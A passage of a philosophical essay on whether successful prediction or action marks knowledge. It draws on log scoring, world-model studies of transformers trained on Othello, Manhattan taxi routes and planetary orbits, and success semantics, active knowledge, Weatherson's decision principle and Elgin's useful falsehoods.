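This score rewards honesty. Suppose you think that the probability of rain is q, but you announce p. The score you should expect is

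q log₂ p + (1 − q) log₂(1 − p).

The slope of this expression in p is proportional to q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero only when p = q, so your expected score is highest when you announce the probability you believe. If you think that rain has a probability of 0.7, you should expect a score of about −0.88 for announcing 0.7 and about −1.10 for exaggerating to 0.9.

The score also rewards detail. Where it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who always announces 50 per cent is right about the frequency of rain but scores −1 every day. A forecaster who could sort the days into those with a 90 per cent chance of rain and those with a 10 per cent chance would average about −0.47.

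A forecaster's logarithmic scores for successive events add up to the logarithm of the probability they gave to the whole series of events that occurred. This is because the probability of a series is the product of the probabilities of each event given the earlier ones, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms.

Only the announced probabilities affect the score. A physicist who works from a theory and a clerk who looks up answers in a long table get the same score if they announce the same probabilities. A forger's chart that happens to be right would also get a perfect score for this coast, although the forger would do badly over many coasts.

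Developers train language models in much the same way. They repeatedly adjust a network to raise the logarithm of the probability it gives to the next piece of text, or *token*. If prediction is the mark of knowledge, such networks should be a good place to find knowledge.

### A silent book and two lamps

The predictive account has trouble with Flint's chemistry textbook, which predicts nothing by itself. One reply is that the book and its reader make the predictions together. We could then measure the book's contribution by how much it improves the reader's predictions, but this is just its usable information for that reader, so we again face the difficulty of choosing the reader.

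A different problem is that two models can get the same score but imply different things about how the world works. Suppose a box has two lamps, X and Y, which change from minute to minute. Each is on half the time, and they are in the same state 90 per cent of the time. Both are therefore on 45 per cent of the time, both off 45 per cent, X alone on 5 per cent and Y alone on 5 per cent.

In one model, lamp X causes lamp Y's state. A random switch controls X, and a faulty wire makes Y match X nine times in ten. In the other model, Y causes X's state in the same way. Both models give "both on" a probability of 1/2 × 9/10 = 0.45, and they also agree on the other three combinations. Their log scores (base 2) will both average about −1.47 a minute, however long we watch the lamps.

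Now suppose somebody turns X on with a separate battery. If X causes Y, then Y will be on with probability 0.9. If Y causes X, the battery has no effect on the switch that controls Y, so Y will be on with probability 0.5. Someone who wants to turn Y on by controlling X needs to know which model is right, and they cannot learn this from past observations.

A defender of the predictive account can reply that what happens after somebody connects a battery is also something to predict. This seems right, and it saves the account from the example. But it changes what the account requires, since a perfect score from watching is no longer enough. A system must also predict the results of actions, perhaps including actions that nobody has yet taken. (Some theorists have proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent that copes well with enough changes of this kind must have learned a causal model.)

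### Why success suggests shared structure

The lamps show that successful prediction doesn't guarantee that a model has the right structure, but it might still be good evidence that the model does. The philosopher of science John Worrall defended a view of this sort in *Structural Realism: The Best of Both Worlds?* (1989).

Worrall wanted to reconcile two arguments about science. One is that the success of our best theories would be a miracle if they had nothing right. In the early nineteenth century, for example, Augustin Fresnel's wave theory of light turned out to imply that the shadow of a small disc should have a bright spot at its centre. This sounded absurd, but experimenters found the spot. The opposing argument is that many successful theories were badly wrong about what exists. Fresnel thought light was a vibration in an elastic medium filling all space, and there is no such medium.

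Worrall answered that Fresnel was wrong about the nature of light but right about its structure. Fresnel's equations for how much light a surface reflects and how much passes through it reappear in James Clerk Maxwell's later theory, which describes light as varying electric and magnetic fields. So lasting success, especially with new kinds of phenomena, is evidence that a theory shares some structure with the world, even if scientists later abandon its account of what the world contains.

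Newman's objection applies here too, because it is trivial to say only that the world has some relations with the structure of Fresnel's equations. But the equations relate particular measurable quantities, such as angles and brightness, and their predictions about these could easily have been wrong. A harder question for Worrall's view is how much structure a given success supports. Years of successful predictions about the lamps would support the 90 per cent link, which both models contain, but not its direction.

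Researchers can look inside a trained network that predicts successfully to see which structure it has. They can also change that structure and check whether the predictions change.

### A game board in a trained network

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the colours of discs across the board, which a list of the squares played so far doesn't directly give.

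Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to continue such lists. It received only the names of the squares, as 60 arbitrary tokens, and no information about the board or the rules. A neural network turns its input into successive layers of numbers, called *activations*, and training adjusts how it does this.

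After the network had trained on 20 million random legal games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent for an untrained network. To check that the network had not just memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another one without any games that began with one of the opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still only 0.02 per cent on sequences that were not in its training data.

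They then looked for the board with *probes*, simple predictors trained to read a given fact from a network's activations. The probes classified each square as empty, black or white, and the best was wrong on 1.7 per cent of squares. Because a powerful probe might compute the board from traces of the moves, they also trained probes of the same kind on a network with random settings. These were wrong on about 26 per cent of squares, so the trained network must have done most of the computation needed to recover the board.

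A probe might be able to read the board from the activations even if the network does not use the board to predict moves. To test this, Li and colleagues changed the activations until the probe's output gave a different colour for one disc, and then checked whether the network's predictions fitted the new board. They counted an error for each legal move missing from the network's top predictions and each illegal move included in them. Over 1,000 cases, the network averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations unchanged. In another 1,000 cases, they created boards that no legal game could produce, and the network averaged 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59.

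These edits are good evidence of what Shea calls an exploited correspondence. The activations match the board, and later layers use them to find legal moves. The network developed this match from being trained only to predict, as Worrall's view would lead us to expect.

Li and colleagues thought that the code for the board was complicated, because probes limited to weighted sums of the activations were wrong on at least 20 per cent of squares. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that these probes had been tested on the colour of each disc, whereas the network represents whether the disc belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. The code for a black disc therefore changes with every turn. Weighted sums could read "mine", "yours" or "empty" with 99.6 per cent accuracy, but "black",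 "white" or "empty" with only 75 per cent. Adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations in each layer was enough to change a disc from "yours" to "mine", with an average of 0.10 errors after the edit.

However, the board representation doesn't explain everything this network does. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about halfway through a game, the network often had the right set of legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the whole board first became readable. They suggest that it has simpler methods for the end of the game, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. Editing the board representation still changed the predictions at this stage, so the network seems to use more than one method at once.

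Later work has both strengthened and limited these results. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven types of language model on Othello. They concluded that all seven learned the board's layout, with up to 99 per cent accuracy in a test that did not rely on labelled examples.

Results from chess are less encouraging. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, had 24 small networks play against opponents that made only legal moves but chose them to provoke an illegal reply. None of the networks always replied legally. One network, trained on ten million random games, made an illegal move in 67 per cent of games against an opponent that moved at random, and in 97 per cent against one that chose whichever move made an illegal reply look most likely. A single illegal move counts as failure,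 so a network could fail in nearly every game and still make mostly legal moves. But Balogh and Jelasity also report that in most of their networks, the board representation their probes found had no effect on the predictions. The probes read only the last layer, so an earlier layer might still hold a board representation that the network uses.

### Taxi routes and the map of Manhattan

A network's legal moves can be very weak evidence that it has a *world model*, an internal structure from which one could derive the states of an environment and the transitions between them. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until all of them are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, every choice is legal in more than 99 per cent of the positions reached by a program that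 picks columns at random. The program doesn't use any information about the board, but its mistakes appear only if we follow the game until a column is full.

Vafa and colleagues applied this lesson to a street map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. They trained networks on routes, each written as a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions. One network learned from the shortest routes between the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides, another from the shortest routes after random changes to street lengths, and a third from random walks through the city.

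All three networks seemed to have learned Manhattan's street map. Almost every top prediction was a legal turn, and the network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97 per cent of new pairs of starting points and destinations. Probes could identify the current intersection from the activations more than 90 per cent of the time.

Vafa and colleagues then tested whole series of turns. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, any series of turns that is possible after one is possible after the other, so a network that keeps track of places should treat the two routes alike. The random-walk network did so only half the time, and the other two did so 10 per cent of the time or less. When a series of turns was possible from one place but not from another, the random-walk network detected the difference in essentially all cases, and the others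 in less than a quarter.

They also tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk network's routes. Their method kept the real intersections and added a false street only when a route could not otherwise fit. The map had streets labelled "northwest" that ran east, and many streets that would have needed flyovers. As a control, they added random errors to correct routes at the network's own error rate. The map from these routes looked much more like Manhattan, so isolated errors did not seem to explain the network's map.

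The experimenters also tested detours by sometimes replacing a network's chosen turn with the legal turn it had rated least likely. Replacing 1 per cent of turns reduced the share of valid routes from the network trained on shortest routes from 99 to 66 per cent, and replacing 10 per cent reduced it to 6 per cent. The network trained on random walks did much better, but it still failed on about half its routes when detours replaced 75 per cent of its turns.

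Language models of the time had a similar problem with puzzles about who sits where. OpenAI's GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had enough clues for a full answer. But when two sets of clues allowed exactly the same seating plans, it usually gave different answers about which further clues were possible, and it scored 0.21 out of 1 for consistency.

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the random-walk network's internal activations and came to a different conclusion. They calculated an average activation pattern for each intersection and used these patterns to read the taxi's position. For 99.6 per cent of intersections, the reading was correct at least 90 per cent of the time. To check whether the network used these patterns, they found pairs of intersections that were each one move from the same destination but needed different moves to reach it.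 They then replaced the pattern for the taxi's real position with the pattern for the other intersection in the pair. In 200 trials, the network produced the correct move for the false position 93 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent when they inserted the pattern for a random intersection and never when they made no edit.

The network had also learned how streets connect the intersections. When Beckmann and colleagues inserted the pattern for one intersection and then gave the network a move, the pattern for the correct next intersection grew the most in 77 per cent of cases. Other activations indicate the direction of the destination. Without them, the network still made legal turns but had great trouble reaching distant places.

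A network with a good map can still make illegal turns if it represents its current position poorly. At each position, this network's activations are a list of 1,600 numbers, and the patterns for thousands of intersections overlap within a small part of that space. When the pattern for the true position weakens, the pattern for another intersection can replace it, and the network may then choose a turn that is legal there but not at the true position. Intersections with the same legal turns tend to have the closest patterns, so many mix-ups do no immediate harm. Mix-ups become more dangerous on long rides that are still far from their destination. Such positions made up 0.1 per cent of those in the training routes but 5.4 per cent in a test like the one behind the strange map.

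This explanation also changes what the test with two routes to one intersection shows. Beckmann and colleagues could read the same correct intersection from the network after both routes in all 146 pairs they examined, including the 94 that failed the test. The network represented its location correctly at that point and went wrong on the difficult route that followed.

They then strengthened the pattern for the correct position throughout each ride. The share of legal routes in the map test rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent, and the share of successful detours rose from 63 to 72 per cent. So a weak representation of position explains some of the failures, but more than a quarter of rides with detours still failed.

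Their defence of the random-walk network also doesn't extend to the others, as the following comparison shows.

| Training routes | Treats routes to the same place alike (Vafa and colleagues) | Recognises differences between places (Vafa and colleagues) | Intersections readable with at least 90 per cent accuracy (Beckmann and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 12.7% |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | 0.05 | 0.24 | 17.1% |
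| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99.6% |

The network trained on shortest routes was excellent at its task but showed little sign of containing a detailed map. It could probably do the task without one, because shortest routes rarely include the odd turns and loops that would make a map useful. The original conclusion still looks about right for that network.

### Planets, ellipses and forces

Johannes Kepler could predict the positions of planets from the ellipses they follow, and Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of force that also applied to many other things. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that can predict orbits has also learned something like Newton's law.

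Researchers trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems, and it predicted positions in new ones almost perfectly. They then trained it a little further on each of 100 artificial tasks to see how it would extend what it had learned. In Newton's theory, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies determine what happens next. A network that had organised its predictions around these quantities should give similar answers to new questions about systems in which they are similar. But this network often gave similar answers for very different systems and different answers for similar ones.

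One task was to predict the force on each planet. According to Newton's law, the force between two bodies with masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r is

F = G m₁m₂/r²,

where G is a constant. After seeing 1 per cent of the true forces in our solar system, the network predicted the rest badly. Vafa and colleagues then trained it on the sizes of forces in 10,000 systems and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its answers. Five different samples of systems gave five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. In one, the force depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of one mass, so distance made no difference at all. As a control, they gave the true masses, positions and velocities to another predictor, and the same search then found Newton's law every time.

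This control had an advantage over the network, which may have had little evidence about how the force on a planet depends on the planet's mass. The force is proportional to that mass, but the orbit of a light planet hardly depends on it. The network did receive the positions, however, and none of the five formulas made the force fall with the square of the distance.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 steps, each with its own token. The network therefore had to learn from scratch that neighbouring steps are close together in space, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues instead trained networks on ordinary numbers and added small random errors to the past positions, so that the networks learned to tolerate errors in their own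 predictions.

The most important factor was how many past positions a network could use. With 100 positions, probes could recover the size and shape of the ellipse from the activations almost perfectly, but the force less well. With only two positions, the reverse was true. Liu and colleagues call the first network Keplerian and the second Newtonian. The Keplerian network made more accurate long-range predictions, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to errors in any one of them. Liu and colleagues conclude that prediction is necessary but not sufficient for having a world model.

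This conclusion relies on probes, so it concerns what can be read from the networks, not what they use. The Keplerian network also has some knowledge of the planets, since planets do follow ellipses. Like the two models of the lamps, the two networks agree closely as long as nothing interferes. If a collision knocked a planet into a new orbit, a network that works out the force from the last two positions could predict correctly again almost at once. A network that fits an ellipse to the last 100 positions would presumably make errors until it had enough new positions. Liu and colleagues expect the Newtonian network to have an advantage of this kind, but they describe this as speculation.

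### Inside and outside the training data

A high score on new examples from the same source as the training data is good evidence that a network hasn't simply memorised those data. It is also evidence that the network has whatever structure it would need to score so well. For example, it is hard to see how a network could predict legal moves in random Othello games so reliably without keeping track of most of the board.

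The score gives much less support to structure that rarely affects it. Suppose a network is nearly certain of the right answer at all but one position in a thousand, where it gives the right answer a probability of 1/2. Its average score falls by only 0.001, so training puts very little pressure on it to improve, even if those positions matter most to a user.

A network may also fail to learn distinctions that do not affect the next prediction. When Vafa and colleagues trained an Othello network to report the whole board, it sometimes got discs wrong in ways that left the set of legal moves unchanged. This is compatible with the very accurate probes in earlier studies, because if mistakes were independent, a probe with 99.6 per cent accuracy on each square would still get at least one square wrong on more than a fifth of boards.

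Testing transfer to a new task can reveal differences between predictors with the same score, but a predictor can fail such a test for several reasons. The random-walk network did badly on detours although it had a good map, and the orbit network did badly partly because of its tokens. A failed transfer test is a reason not to rely on the network for that task, but it doesn't show whether the network lacks the relevant structure or fails to use it.

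Researchers have to change something inside the network to separate these possibilities, as in the experiments with Othello boards and taxi positions. If an edit changes the predictions in the right way, the network was using the edited structure, at least in the situations tested. But the edit cannot show that the structure is correct. If we edited a predictor that wrongly treated Y as the cause of X, its predictions might change exactly as that mistaken model implies. Somebody would have to connect the battery to X and watch Y to find the mistake.

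These experiments mostly used small networks trained on one kind of data, so they provide little evidence about how much structure a large general-purpose model has learned. They do suggest that, on the predictive account, knowledge always covers a particular range of circumstances, and that a system can know a city well for ordinary rides but badly for detours. A defender of the account still has to say which range matters. For a system that acts, an obvious choice is the circumstances its own actions might bring about.

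## Success in action as the mark of knowledge

Because people mostly want correct expectations in order to act on them, we might judge a representation directly by whether the actions based on it succeed. An old objection is that a lucky guess can pass this test. In Plato's *Meno* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1924), Socrates describes two men who guide others to the town of Larissa. One knows the way, and the other has never been there but has a correct opinion about which road to take. Both get their companions there, and Socrates concludes that true opinion guides action as well as knowledge does.

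Meno suggests that someone with knowledge will always find the right way, whereas someone with a true opinion will find it only sometimes. Socrates answers that a true opinion never misleads anyone as long as it stays true. Meno then wonders why people value knowledge more. Socrates compares true opinions to the statues of the legendary sculptor Daedalus, which were supposed to run away unless they were tied down. He says true opinions are as useful as knowledge while we have them, but we soon lose them unless we tie them down by working out the reasons for them, which turns them into lasting knowledge.

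Suppose a stranger at a fork in the road insists that Larissa is to the left. A guide who has only an opinion that it is to the right has no good reason to prefer that opinion to the stranger's. A guide who remembers that the right-hand road follows the river to the town can ignore the stranger. So knowledge makes a difference on journeys where something might change the guide's mind, but not on easy ones. A merely stubborn guide would ignore the stranger too, but would also ignore a warning that a flood had destroyed the bridge. Plato's answer therefore requires the guide to have reasons as well as a lasting belief.

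### Maps by which we steer

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey tied belief to action. *The Next Swan*, an essay on his philosophy, quotes his description of a belief as "a map of neighbouring space by which we steer". On this view, a belief is a state that tends to produce certain actions, and its strength is the strength of that tendency, not of any feeling. His *General Propositions and Causality*, a manuscript from 1929, treats general laws as rules for judging new cases, of the form "if I meet an F, I shall regard it as a G", rather than as maps. A chemist who believes that acids turn litmus red, for example, has a rule for what to expect of the next piece of litmus.

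Ramsey suggested in 1927 how actions could determine what a simple belief is about. His example was a chicken that avoids a certain kind of caterpillar. Avoiding the caterpillars is useful if and only if they are poisonous, so we can call this behaviour a belief that they are poisonous. Nanay (2012) points out in *Success semantics* that Ramsey did not mean this account to cover beliefs that people consciously express in words.

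Jamie Whyte extended the idea to all beliefs in 1990. According to his *success semantics*, a belief is true under whatever condition guarantees that the action it would cause together with any given desire will fulfil that desire.

Suppose a skipper has a belief about the water near a buoy, but we don't yet know its content. When she wants to reach the harbour without running aground, the belief makes her pass to the west of the buoy, and she will succeed if there is no sandbank there. On another day she wants to run her boat onto sand to clean its hull, and the same belief makes her steer to the east, where she will succeed if there is a sandbank. Success on both days is guaranteed only if there is sand to the east and none to the west, so this is what she believes. If we had considered only the first desire, we would have concluded only that she believes there is no sandbank to the west.

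On this account, nothing gives the marks on the orbiting rock a content, because the rock causes no actions. A ship's chart that sinks before anyone uses it causes no actions either, but Whyte's formula concerns the actions a belief *would* cause. If we extend the formula to charts, the sunken chart can still have the content that would have made the crew's voyages succeed. The recorder's data have no content of this kind until we specify someone who would act on them.

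### Desires, other beliefs and cancelling errors

The account may be circular. Reaching the harbour fulfils the skipper's desire because that is what she desires, so we have explained the content of her belief by relying on the content of her desire. Ramsey's chicken avoids this problem, because we can say what is useful to a chicken without mentioning its desires. But people often want things that are not useful to them, and a smoker who finds a cigarette has still succeeded. Defining what someone desires as whatever makes the desire go away also fails, because a punch in the stomach can take away someone's appetite without being what the person wanted. Teleosemantics can replace desires with what selection favoured, but the account then depends on history again.

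The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith raised a related objection, that theories like Whyte's tie content too closely to success for content to explain it. We normally say that the skipper reached the harbour because her belief was true, but this seems to explain very little if "true" just means "such that actions based on it succeed". *Representational Content and the Keys to Success* argues that attributions of content can still explain success well on such theories. The skipper's case gives this view some support, because "there is sand to the east and none to the west" describes the sea without mentioning success, and it explains two quite different results.

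The success of an action also depends on more than one belief. If the skipper is right about the sandbank but confuses east with west, she will run aground. Nanay describes the usual reply, which treats beliefs like the unknowns in a set of equations. One action may depend on beliefs B₁, B₂ and B₃, and another on B₁, B₄ and B₅. The content of B₁ is what it contributes to every such action, given that the other beliefs are true.

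False beliefs can also produce success. González de Prado Salas (2018), in *Still Unsuccessful*, gives the example of someone who wrongly thinks that the four o'clock train leaves at five but catches it because their watch is an hour fast. Similarly, suppose a harbour lies at a bearing of 40 degrees, but a ship's chart puts it at 50 degrees and its compass reads 10 degrees too high. If the crew steer until the compass shows 50 degrees, their true heading is 40 degrees and they reach the harbour.

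Whyte, Jérôme Dokic and Pascal Engel, who all defend success semantics, reply that *all* the actions that might follow from a belief will succeed only if the belief is true. If the crew buy a good compass and keep the chart, they will be about ten miles off course after sixty miles. So one successful voyage is weak evidence that the chart is right.

This works as long as the chart and the compass can be used separately. If the crew always used them together, every voyage would succeed, and we could equally say that the chart correctly shows what this compass will read on the way to each harbour. We could not tell from success alone whether the ship had two faulty instruments or one unusual convention. Someone examining a closed system could easily face this problem, because its parts may never have worked with any others.

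### Obstacles nobody thought of

Robert Brandom raised what is probably the most discussed objection to success semantics. Even if all of someone's beliefs are true, an action can fail because of something they have no belief about. In Nanay's example, a person correctly believes that there are cookies in the kitchen cupboard but has no idea that it is locked. The true beliefs do not guarantee success, so Whyte's formula gives the wrong condition.

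Whyte answered that anyone who acts also believes that nothing will get in the way. This belief is false when the cupboard is locked, so the failure is no longer a counterexample. Nanay objects that it is unclear what makes us attribute such a belief. People don't seem to need it in order to act. They only have to lack the belief that something will stop them, and they often try things they expect to have only a fair chance of working. If we instead define it as whatever extra belief would guarantee success when true, then true beliefs guarantee success by definition. Brandom had similarly complained that the guarantee would then have nothing to do with what the other beliefs are about.

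González de Prado Salas thinks this charge of emptiness is too quick, because we could still learn about a particular belief by comparing different actions based on it. For example, someone who believes that the water in a pot is boiling might cook pasta in it, which will fail if the pasta is rotten, or use it to mark 100 degrees on a thermometer, which will fail if the water is very salty. Comparing the two actions shows that neither the state of the pasta nor the salt is part of the belief.

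But some obstacles affect both actions. At very low air pressure, water boils at a much lower temperature, which spoils both the pasta and the thermometer. We could look for a third action that doesn't depend on air pressure, but it might share some other obstacle with the first two. Nobody is disposed to perform unlimited kinds of action on the basis of one belief, and animals and young children may perform only a few. So comparing actions may never separate the content of the belief from the many background conditions that success requires.

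Simon Blackburn reversed the formula by claiming that truth helps to explain success when success is not an accident, rather than that truth guarantees success. On his account, a mental word refers to a thing if, when actions based on thoughts containing the word succeed, they typically do so partly because of something about that thing. An action that fails because a cupboard is locked is therefore no problem for the account, which covers only actions that succeed.

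González de Prado Salas replies that background conditions also help explain success. A bird catches an insect partly because of where the insect is and partly because of the state of the air. We usually mention only the insect, but somebody studying flight might mention only the air. If what counts as the explanation depends on our interests, it cannot determine what the bird's brain state is about. He does not consider this objection decisive. Blackburn could say that we should explain why the bird caught this insect rather than missing it. That would exclude background conditions that never vary, but some of them do vary.

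Nanay gives up the guarantee and limits the theory to the states that directly guide an action, which he calls *pragmatic representations*. He thinks these differ from beliefs. Someone who puts on goggles that shift everything to the left at first misses when throwing a ball at a basket, then learns to hit it, and misses again after taking the goggles off. Their beliefs about where the basket is stay the same while they relearn the throw without the goggles, so something else must be guiding their arm.

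On Nanay's account, such a state is correct under condition C if C makes the action it guides more likely to succeed, whatever else is in the person's mind:

P(success | C) > P(success | not C).

Someone who reaches for an apple is more likely to grasp it if the apple is where the state guiding their reach represents it to be. The theory doesn't imply that they will succeed, since something else could still go wrong.

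Too many conditions pass this test. González de Prado Salas considers a frog that aims its tongue at a fly. A frog in the northern hemisphere is more likely to catch the fly if the fly is also in the northern hemisphere. Its chances are even better if the fly is slightly to the right of where the frog aims than if it is anywhere else in the universe, since a gust of wind might push the tongue that way. If we choose the condition that raises the chances most, we get "the fly is exactly there, there is no wind, and no leaf is in the way", which brings back all the obstacles.

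So success seems to limit what a state can be about without determining it. An engineer who already has a short list of possible contents could use success and failure to choose among them, as we did with the skipper, but nobody has shown how to produce the list from success alone.

Even a complete success semantics would only explain what makes a belief true. It would treat the two guides to Larissa alike, because their opinions would have the same content and both be true. Ramsey explained knowledge separately. As *Ramsey's Reliabilism* notes, he proposed in 1929 that it depends on reliability, decades before other philosophers made this view well known.

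### Knowledge as ability

The philosopher of science Hasok Chang connects knowledge with action more directly. His *Active Knowledge* starts from knowing how to do something rather than from having true statements. His many examples from science include knowing how to sequence DNA, measure humidity, classify the elements and make a superconductor. Chang calls this kind of ability *active knowledge* and argues that a theory that begins with belief can only deal with it awkwardly.

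Chang describes scientific work as a set of activities, each with a recognisable aim. When Antoine Lavoisier and his colleagues reformed chemistry in the eighteenth century, they collected gases, identified substances by standard tests, burned organic materials to analyse them, and weighed what went into and came out of each reaction. They coordinated these activities to find out what substances are made of. Chang does not deny that the chemists also learned facts, but he wants to know how those facts helped them. He thinks even defining a unit such as the metre requires people to build instruments and agree on procedures.

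On this account, the chemistry textbook has no active knowledge because it cannot make any molecules, but it helps a trained reader to gain some. The reader needs training because somebody who has memorised the book may still be unable to carry out the reactions. Chang distinguishes knowing how to do a thing from merely knowing how people do it.

As a test for knowledge in general, ability seems both too strict and too loose. A harbour pilot who loses the use of both arms can no longer steer a ship but still knows where the sandbank is. A guide with only a lucky opinion about the road can get to Larissa, provided nobody talks him out of it. We could require an ability to cope with changes. Chang quotes Anthony Kenny's suggestion that to know is to be able to adjust one's behaviour, in ways not fixed beforehand, to pursue one's goals. This would exclude a guide whom any stranger could mislead,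 and also a thermostat, which can keep a room warm but responds to changes in only one way. But Chang intends active knowledge to describe people and other living agents who inquire into things, so the concept is little help to Flint's tester in deciding whether a closed system contains such an agent.

### What one may take as given

Knowledge may also matter to action because it lets people stop considering certain possibilities. In *Knowledge*, Weatherson (2024) gives the example of Ragnar, who must decide whether to walk to work or take the bus. The example assigns each outcome a number for how good it would be for him.

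| | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | 0 | 5 |
| Bus | 3 | 4 |

If the probability of rain is 0.4, the expected value of walking is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 5 = 3, and the expected value of the bus is 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.6. Ragnar should therefore take the bus, although it probably won't rain. But according to Weatherson's principle, someone who knows that a possibility is not actual may leave it out of the table. So if Ragnar knows it will stay dry, he may delete the column for rain, compare 5 with 4, and walk.

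Weatherson argues for his principle with a puzzle about two ice-cream trucks on a beach. There are five places in a row, with two customers at each, and customers go to the nearest truck or split equally if the trucks are the same distance away. Each owner must choose a place without knowing the other's choice. A truck at either end always sells less than it would one place further in, so no sensible owner will go there. A truck in the middle sells more than it would in the second place unless the rival is at the end next to the second place, in which case it sells seven ice creams instead of eight. An owner who knows the rival is sensible can ignore this case and choose the middle. Weatherson thinks this reasoning is clearly correct and requires his principle.

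A decision table can be useless if it leaves nothing out. Somebody planning a party around the American football championship would have to include the possibility that none of the league's 32 teams wins it. That could happen because the league cancelled the final, which would be terrible for the party, or because it admitted an exciting new team, which would be excellent. Weatherson points out that the planner cannot sensibly give this possibility a single value, so a table that includes it is useless.

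Weatherson's principle implies that what someone knows can depend on what they stand to lose if they are wrong. Suppose a fisherman in a small boat and the captain of a loaded tanker have read the same recent survey of a channel, which is in fact clear. Each has reason to allow a one-in-a-thousand chance that the sand has moved. The fisherman would lose little by running aground, so he may ignore this chance. The captain may not, because running aground would cost far more than a thousand times as much as a detour. According to the principle, the captain therefore does not know that the channel is clear, although the fisherman may know it on the same evidence.

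Many people would prefer to say that both of them know but the captain should check anyway. The ice-cream trucks do not really settle this. Weatherson generalises from the puzzle because it seems to be an arbitrary case, but its stakes are very low, since an owner who wrongly ignores a possibility loses only one sale. Still, his view gives a clear answer to Meno's question, which is that a guide who knows the way may stop asking for directions, while one with only a correct opinion should keep asking.

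### Useful falsehoods

If success were the mark of knowledge, a false representation that worked well enough might count as knowledge. Catherine Elgin's *True Enough* defends something close to this for science. Frigg and Nguyen, in *Mirrors Without Warnings*, present her problem as a conflict between three claims:

- a representation must be true to be acceptable in inquiry;
- we must take the claims of science literally;
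- much acceptable science is literally false.

One of Elgin's examples is the Hardy–Weinberg model of inheritance. Suppose a gene comes in two forms, A and a, and each animal inherits two copies. If half the animals have AA, 20 per cent have Aa and 30 per cent have aa, then A makes up p = 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 of all copies, and a makes up q = 0.4. The model predicts these proportions in the next generation:

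AA: p² = 0.36; Aa: 2pq = 0.48; aa: q² = 0.16.

The prediction requires an infinite population that mates at random, with no mutation and no advantage for any combination of genes. No real population is like this, and Elgin denies that real populations are even nearly infinite. But biologists use the model to work out what would happen without evolution, so that they can see what evolution does. If far fewer than 16 per cent of the animals they count are aa, for instance, they have a reason to look for something that kills aa animals. Elgin calls such a model a *felicitous falsehood*, an inaccurate representation whose inaccuracy does not stop it from serving its purpose. She concludes that we should give up the requirement of truth and make understanding, not knowledge, the central aim of science.

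Frigg and Nguyen agree that scientists need such models, but deny that we must take them literally. Passengers ignore the even spacing of stations on the metro map, so the map is true in every respect they rely on. Similarly, biologists need not read the Hardy–Weinberg model as describing an infinite population.

This seems the better account where users agree on how to read a model. It also suits the idea of an exploited correspondence, since only the relations a system relies on contribute to the content. But it makes it easier for a model to count as true, because whenever a model works despite an error, we might be tempted to decide that nobody was meant to read the mistaken part literally. We can resist this only if we have evidence about how people use the model that is independent of its success.

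### Fitness and truth

The psychologist Donald Hoffman and his colleagues argued that evolution does not favour accurate perception. In their computer simulations, players competed for territories that held different amounts of a resource. Some players perceived the amounts, while others perceived only categories that reflected how much a territory would benefit them. Players who benefited more had more offspring. When a moderate amount was best and too much was as bad as too little, the players who perceived only benefits could drive the others to extinction. Hoffman compares perception to the icons on a computer screen, which are useful but look nothing like the circuits they control.

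A small example shows why this can happen. A thirsty animal has to choose between two pools, each equally likely to have any salt level from 1 to 8. Levels 1 to 8 are worth 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 3, 2 and 1 to it. Its senses can give only two signals. If they distinguish low levels (1 to 4) from high ones (5 to 8), the signals don't help it choose, because both kinds of pool are worth 2.5 on average. If they distinguish middling levels (3 to 6) from the rest, the animal can choose a middling pool, worth 3.5 on average, whenever there is one. A quarter of the time both pools are extreme and it gets 1.5 on average, so its overall average is 3.

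According to success semantics, the signal for a middling pool means that the salt level is between 3 and 6, which is true whenever the signal occurs. The animal has correct information about which pools suit it but lacks information about which are saltier. The example therefore gives no reason to think that useful perceptions are false, though it suggests they may leave out most of what is there.

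The philosopher Manolo Martínez replied that Hoffman's argument works only for very simple agents that rely on a single cue. Most animals have to combine information from different channels, and he argues that they must first form a picture of how things are to work out what is useful. Marlene Berke and her colleagues objected that if perception stays the same while goals change, it has to serve all of those goals. A stick, for example, does not look completely different when people want to know if it would burn and when they want to know if it would make a good weapon. In their evolutionary simulations, the difference between perceiving usefulness and perceiving the world accurately disappeared as the number of independent goals increased.

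The same effect occurs at the pools. Suppose the animal is thirsty half the time and short of salt the other half, and that when it is short of salt, each pool is worth half its salt level. The table shows what the animal gets on average with different senses.

| What the animal can distinguish | When thirsty | When short of salt | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low from high | 2.5 | 2.75 | 2.63 |
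| Middling from extreme | 3 | 2.25 | 2.63 |
| Both | 3 | 2.88 | 2.94 |

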